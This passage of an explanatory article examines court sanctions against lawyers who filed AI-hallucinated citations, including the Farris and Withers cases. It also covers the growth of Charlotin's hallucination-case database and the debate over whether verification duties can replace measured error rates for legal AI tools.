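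In a similar case before *Withers*, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three Butler Snow lawyers in July 2025, even though the firm had policies and had repeatedly issued internal warnings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). Courts have since become stricter. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that on 3 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, in an order that sets a precedent.

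### False quotations from a specialist tool

In *Farris*, Steven Howe, the lawyer appointed to represent a defendant in a drug case, had a staff member upload court documents to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the appeal brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief attributed three quotations to real authorities that did not contain them. It also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

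Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. He spent six hours supplementing the draft but admitted that he had not adequately verified it. He could have looked up the three quotations in minutes, whereas checking only that the cases existed would have revealed no errors.

The court removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and referred him for possible discipline. The defendant had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges said that a vendor's good reputation does not reduce a lawyer's duty to check, and that Howe should not have left staff to supervise the AI's work. They did not consider whether Thomson Reuters should have designed CoCounsel to compare quotations with its own database, because that question was not before them. It will seldom arise in a hearing about a lawyer's conduct.

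The judges first became suspicious because of the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then found the false quotations when they studied the brief. They might still have found them if Howe had renamed the file, but a busier court might not have looked.

### What the case database counts

The usual measure of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. According to Vaquill (2026), a vendor, the database had 2,184 cases after its last update on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Williams gives more than 2,293 in an undated revision of his paper, which is probably later.

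The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. It grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October, compared with fewer than two decisions a day during 2025. The steady pace in 2026 might mean that the problem has stopped accelerating, but it could also reflect how quickly Charlotin can find and add cases.

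The total of 2,184 is also a poor measure of how often lawyers invent cases, because it combines very different people and errors. Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison (2025) quotes. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated cases. An entry Charlotin added for an immigration case in the UK's Upper Tribunal in November 2025 lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones, and the tribunal referred the lawyer to the Bar's regulator.

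The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. Williams cites the nearest substitute, a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of complaints in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. But the 18% can't simply serve as the denominator, because detection software makes mistakes and complaints usually cite few cases.

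Charlotin's database covers only court decisions, so a missed clause in a contract never appears. A brief that omits the leading case appears only if a judge also finds hallucinated material in it. A misstated holding appears only if an opponent or judge reads the case and the court then attributes the mistake to AI. The database is therefore best at recording the errors that are easiest to find. If vendors eliminate invented cases, the number of entries could fall while the errors that matter more to clients continue.

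### Does procedure replace evidence?

Williams, who works for the Appellate Division of New York's Supreme Court, examined the rules, policies, bar reports and training materials on AI in the state's courts. He argues that when institutions cannot find evidence on how often legal AI fails, they rely on procedure instead. They require policies, training, checklists and human review, which they can document without knowing whether any of it works.

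Guidance on legal AI calls for performance figures that nobody has. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide for legal aid organisations tells them to measure error rates themselves. The New York State Bar Association concedes that independent benchmarks are unavailable, but still tells lawyers to vet products for "reliability, accuracy, and security". When the court system approves an AI product for its own staff, it finds only that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it does any particular legal task well.

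Judges have had to improvise ways to check AI-assisted work. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, a judge tested whether an expert could rely on Microsoft's Copilot for a financial calculation by asking it the same question on three computers, and got three slightly different answers. Williams cites the view of Gerald Lebovits, another New York judge, that the only evidence courts now have about AI-assisted work is evidence of process, such as draft histories and prompt logs. Even that may be hard to get, because a New York court held in June 2026 that a litigant's prompts have conditional protection as trial preparation material.

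Williams wants computing researchers and lawyers to build shared tests that measure failure rates for each legal task and each version of a product, along with software that organisations can run on their own confidential documents. He models this on technology-assisted review, whose measurable results courts have accepted for more than a decade. He acknowledges that a written memo is much harder to score than a yes-or-no decision about a document.

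The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Farris* contains the strongest reply to Williams, although the judges did not write it as one. They hold that the duty to verify citations and legal propositions applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". A lawyer can open a cited case without knowing a product's error rate. If she learned that the product misquotes only one case in a thousand, she would still have to check each quotation, and a published rate might tempt her to stop checking. The duty also stays the same when a vendor changes its model.

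The reply is right about citations and quotations. *Withers* supports the reply more than it supports Williams, who uses the case to show that a policy can require verification without specifying how much a tool and task need. In that case, Kathryn Williams did no checking, rather than misjudging how much was enough, and she already had good evidence that the software was unsuitable for Mississippi law. A measured failure rate would probably not have changed what she did.

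The reply is much weaker for omissions, because a duty to check doesn't tell a lawyer when to repeat the research. If tests showed that a product misses controlling authority in 2% of routine contract questions and 30% of questions about procedure, she could repeat the research only for procedure. She can't make that choice well from experience, because she doesn't know about the omissions she missed.

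A duty to check also assumes that the person can check. New York's model rule applies equally to people without lawyers, and Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A tenant who drafts her own defence with ChatGPT can search for a case name, but she may be unable to tell whether a real case supports her argument, and she has no colleague to ask. Published error rates for each task would help her decide whether to use the tool.

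Neither side knows how well the personal duty works, either. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, but its persistence doesn't show how much worse it would be without them.

Courts could measure part of this themselves by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone suspected AI. If 1% of filings contained an invented or misquoted authority, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about ten, enough to place the true rate roughly between 0.5% and 1.8%. Software could do the first pass, but people would have to check its results. In a test that Williams describes, the citation checker that found the most errors (83%) also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Courts could repeat the sampling each year to see whether a new rule had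 reduced errors, which they can't tell from a growing list of sanctioned lawyers.
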